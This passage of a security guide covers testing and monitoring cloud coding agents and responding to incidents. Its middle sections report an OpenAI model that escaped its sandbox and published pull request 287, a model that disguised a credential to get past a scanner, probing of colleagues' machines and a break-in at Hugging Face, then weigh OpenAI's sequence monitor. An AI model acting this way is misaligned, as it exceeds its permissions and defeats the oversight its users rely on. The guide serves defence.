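| She pushes the same line to "main" from her own computer | GitHub rejects the push | The rule is missing, the company's plan doesn't enforce it, or Ana can bypass it |
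| She asks Copilot to open a pull request | The workflow waits for someone to press "Approve and run workflows" | An administrator has removed the wait |
| She marks that pull request as ready, then tries to approve and merge it | Her approval doesn't count, and she can't merge | The repository requires no approval, or GitHub doesn't treat her as the requester |

A test shows whether a limit works only if the agent attempts the prohibited action. If the model declines to change "main", Ana learns how it responded to one request, but not whether the limit would stop a model that tried. She should check the session log for the attempt and the error it produced. Telling the agent that this is an authorised test on a disposable repository makes a refusal less likely.

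She also needs to check that the outside page loads on her own computer and that an allowed page loads in the agent's session. Otherwise, a website that is down or a sandbox with a broken connection would look like a working firewall.

Ana also pushes to "main" herself to test the repository's rules, because Copilot's credential should keep that branch unchanged even if there are no rules. Without her push, the company could pass the test with Copilot, switch to Claude Code and discover that nothing protects the live service.

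The expected results differ for other products. In Codex, Ana saves the made-up key as a Codex secret and asks about it in the agent phase, when it should be gone. With internet access off, every address should fail, so the comparison needs a second environment with an allowlist. Claude Code pushes with the developer's GitHub access, so the harmless workflow should start at once, and only GitHub's rule should stop a push to "main". The company has to repeat that check for each developer who connects an account, because Carla's account may be able to bypass the rule. With Jules, the outside page should load, and it is more useful to check who opened the pull request and whether that person can approve it.

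A pass shows that each limit stopped one simple attempt on one day, not how the limits would fare against an agent that kept looking for a way around them. It's worth repeating the test when the company changes its GitHub plan, moves to its own runners or connects another product, and when a vendor announces a change to permissions.

### Records of what the agent did

If a limit fails later, the company will have to use records to work out what happened. Copilot leaves more records on GitHub than the other products do, but every product's records have gaps.

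GitHub's firewall warnings cover only blocked requests. If the agent sent the registry token to an allowed address or through an MCP server, Ben would see nothing unusual. A pull request without warnings is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says the session log shows Copilot's internal reasoning and the tools it used. The tool calls are better evidence of what Copilot did than its stated reasoning, but they may still be incomplete, since an entry for running the tests might not show everything the tests did.

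Anyone with access to the repository can read a cloud session, and users can archive it but not delete it. Investigators therefore don't have to worry that a colleague has erased the session. The drawback is that if a user pastes a customer's complaint into the prompt, the customer's details remain visible to everyone on the project.

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced on 20 March a link in each Copilot commit that makes its session easy to find. Two weeks later, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that Copilot would sign its commits. GitHub uses a commit's cryptographic signature to check who made the commit and whether anyone has altered it since, and it labels commits "Verified" if they pass. Before this change, Copilot couldn't work in repositories that required signed commits.

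The "Verified" label on a Copilot commit rules out the possibility that someone passed off their own commit as Copilot's. It doesn't assess the code, so if an injection led Copilot to write a backdoor, the commit would have the same label as an ordinary bug fix. Attribution is harder with Claude Code. GitHub's list of recent pushes would probably show Ana's name whether she or the agent had pushed, so the company would also need Anthropic's record of the session.

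GitHub's audit log records security-related actions across a company's account. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an agent's entry includes the action, the person who initiated it and the session identifier if the action came from a session. Only enterprise owners can use this view of the log, which goes back 180 days. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced on 2 July that some enterprises can also stream Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to their own log system. GitHub trims any record over 1 MB and marks it as truncated, so the end of a long response may be missing.

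A company with three developers probably won't have most of this. GitHub's *Investigation tools for security incidents* explains that the audit log on the Free and Team plans doesn't show Git events, such as pushes and repository downloads. Organisations outside an enterprise can see at most seven days of these events and can't stream the log elsewhere. The audit log doesn't record who viewed a page on any plan, so it can't show who read a leaked file in a browser.

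Workflow logs are available on every plan, and GitHub keeps them for 90 days by default. They contain only what a program prints, so a test could send the registry token to an attacker without leaving a trace in them. GitHub destroys its own runners after each job and keeps only the logs, so nobody can examine the machine afterwards. A company that uses its own runners could record their network traffic, but it would also have more to secure.

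GitHub's code search covers only the default branch, a gap that matters particularly with agents. If Copilot left a suspicious script on an unmerged branch, the search would not find it. A company would have to download the branches and search them locally.

### Pull request 287

The OpenAI model that opened an unauthorised pull request while working on NanoGPT had kept looking for a way around its limits. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), it was an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. It was not the Codex cloud product. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better way to reduce the learning rate towards the end of training. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the language model.

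The model was supposed to post this only to Slack, but it got past its sandbox's restrictions and published it as pull request 287 in the contest's public repository. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several contestants had already read it and used the method. OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it, with results ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect had set to work on the same contest. According to OpenAI, Opus saw the pull request and built on the method.

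Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains how a method can spread this quickly, though it doesn't mention pull request 287 by number. The agents it describes could read the repository's current pull requests, and they needed other contestants' records to keep improving. The contest relies on people and agents copying what others publish, and anyone who has read a pull request can still use its idea after it is closed.

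The consequences seem to have been mild. The contest gained a useful method, contestants cited its source, and OpenAI doesn't report that the submission exposed any personal data. But OpenAI could no longer choose whether or when to publish its result. If the pull request had contained customers' names, closing it would not have undone the disclosure either, and people who had read the names might have misused them.

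### Why the merge gate didn't help

Two things went wrong, and each needs its own fix. The sandbox failed to block outside access, and the pull request did harm by becoming public, before anyone had to decide whether to merge it.

Branch rules let a maintainer reject bad code in a pull request with little harm done, but they don't protect private information, because readers can copy it without a merge. Even if the contest's repository had had every rule in the booking service's table, OpenAI's method would still have become public.

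A cloud coding agent could publish something private while staying within its limits. Suppose the booking company keeps its calendar library in a public repository and gives Copilot a tool that can look up customers' bookings. Copilot needs realistic data for a test, so it copies 50 real bookings into a file and pushes its branch. Copilot has permission to make this push, and every check in the acceptance test would still pass. Ben might notice the names when he reviews the pull request an hour later, but by then anyone could have copied them.

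If the sandbox is weak, the company should use a stronger one. For public repositories, it should also keep private data and the tools that can reach it out of the session. Reading a Codex diff before opening the pull request helps only if the developer checks for material that shouldn't be made public. A developer looking for bugs may accept private test data because it makes the tests pass.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

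After pull request 287 and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. The largest change was a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions in a session.

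Ordinary safeguards approve or block one action at a time, so they can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that together do something unacceptable. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model disguised a credential and openly stated that this was to get past a security scanner. In the calendar library, looking up bookings, writing a test file and pushing a branch are all normal. A monitor would have to connect these steps to detect that private data was about to become public.

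OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. Monitoring works best when the model takes a long time to do damage. The model behind pull request 287 spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, which would have given a monitor plenty of time to intervene. Copilot, however, could publish the 50 bookings within minutes, using only routine commands.

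Unnecessary pauses waste the user's time, and a developer who sees too many may start clicking "continue" without looking. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI hasn't published how often the monitor pauses sessions unnecessarily.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards catch some failures of the kinds OpenAI already knew about.

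OpenAI reports neither the number of cases in its test nor the share that the safeguards caught, so the result isn't a detection rate. It also warns that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing again, because its behaviour varies and OpenAI couldn't recreate the original conditions exactly. If the safeguards caught nothing in a rerun, there may have been nothing to catch. Because OpenAI chose situations it had already noticed, the test provides little information about failures that nobody had seen.

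The severity ratings are also OpenAI's own. In one "low-severity" miss, the model explored its user's other machines, then tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines, all without good reason. The damage was apparently slight, but a security team might rate the attempt as more serious. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, though the report can't include anything that went undetected.

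OpenAI had admitted similar uncertainty about an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor's latest version scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but that OpenAI couldn't confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use.

An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other outside systems and that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert on 27 June.

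### Responding to a suspected failure

Suppose a Copilot pull request contains a firewall warning about an address nobody recognises, and the command in the warning reads the registry token. The firewall blocked that request, but another could have left by a route the firewall doesn't cover. GitHub's *Responding to a security incident* advises treating a warning as real unless the team can quickly rule it out, and scaling back the response later if the evidence allows.

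Ben should stop the session first. Copilot also accepts new instructions during a session, but it finishes its current tool call before following them, which is too slow if that call might be sending data out. Stopping the session ends the agent's run but leaves the commits it has already pushed, so he also has to cancel any workflow running those commits and turn off any automation that could restart the agent.

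The company should then revoke all credentials that the agent or its code could have used. It should do this before studying the logs closely, because an attacker can use a stolen token in the meantime. GitHub's temporary workflow token expires when its job ends, so it rarely needs attention afterwards, but a stored token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

GitHub's *Preparing for security incidents* recommends planning these steps in advance. For the booking service, a short list is enough, as long as at least two developers can carry out each step.

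| Credential | Where to revoke it | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's registry token | The package registry | New agent tasks that need private packages |
| The test workflow's registry token | The package registry | Tests on every pull request |
| The deployment key | The cloud provider | Releases, including an urgent fix |
| A developer's GitHub access for Claude Code | GitHub | That developer's agent sessions |

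In Ben's case, the agent's registry token must be revoked immediately. The test workflow's token should be revoked too if the workflow has run the agent's code. The deployment key is a harder decision because revoking it also prevents the company from releasing a repair. If an environment limited to "main" protects the key and nobody has merged the agent's work, the company can probably leave the key in place while checking whether it leaked. If there is any real possibility that it did, revoking it is better, since a few hours without releases would do less harm than a leaked key.

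Next, someone preserves the evidence by copying the firewall warning, saving the session log, downloading the workflow logs and making a local copy of the agent's branch. If the company's plan shows Git events, the company should export those first, because GitHub deletes them after seven days. GitHub advises deleting a malicious branch at once so that nothing can run it, but a local copy takes only moments, so Ben can make one before he deletes the branch. The saved files may contain the token or customers' data, so the company should keep them somewhere that no agent can read.

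The team can now follow GitHub's *Investigation areas* and look for pushes to oddly named branches, force-pushes, and workflow runs at unusual times or by unfamiliar users. An attacker may also have created a way back in, so the team should check for new login keys, newly installed apps, and new webhooks, which automatically send information about a repository to another address. It should also check for deleted branch rules. The package registry's records can show whether someone used the token from an unfamiliar place.

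There may also be an innocent explanation. The agent may have been looking for a missing package, and the unfamiliar address may belong to the package's publisher. If so, the company has lost an hour and replaced a token. The team should look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations, such as an issue comment that told the agent to contact that address.

The team reverts any merged changes after the inspection, when it knows which ones to undo. It should revert them sooner if the live service is still harming customers, for example by sending wrong refunds. The team also has to remove the cause, such as an injected comment or a tampered package, and reset any saved environment that might contain it. GitHub suggests assigning some of the follow-up work to Copilot, which may be fine for routine jobs, but an agent shouldn't repair its own failure before anyone knows why it happened.

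Finally, the company notifies the people affected, who could include customers whose bookings leaked, the registry's operator, or the maintainers of another project if the agent posted there. This step comes last because the company needs to know what to tell them, but it can't wait until it knows everything. Privacy laws may set a short deadline for reporting leaked personal data, so Carla should ask for legal advice as soon as a leak looks likely. The company should tell recipients which data was exposed, how long it was exposed, and what they need to do, such as change a password.

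Ana repeats the acceptance test in the disposable repository before anyone assigns the agent another task. If none of her checks would have caught the failure, she adds a harmless check that would.
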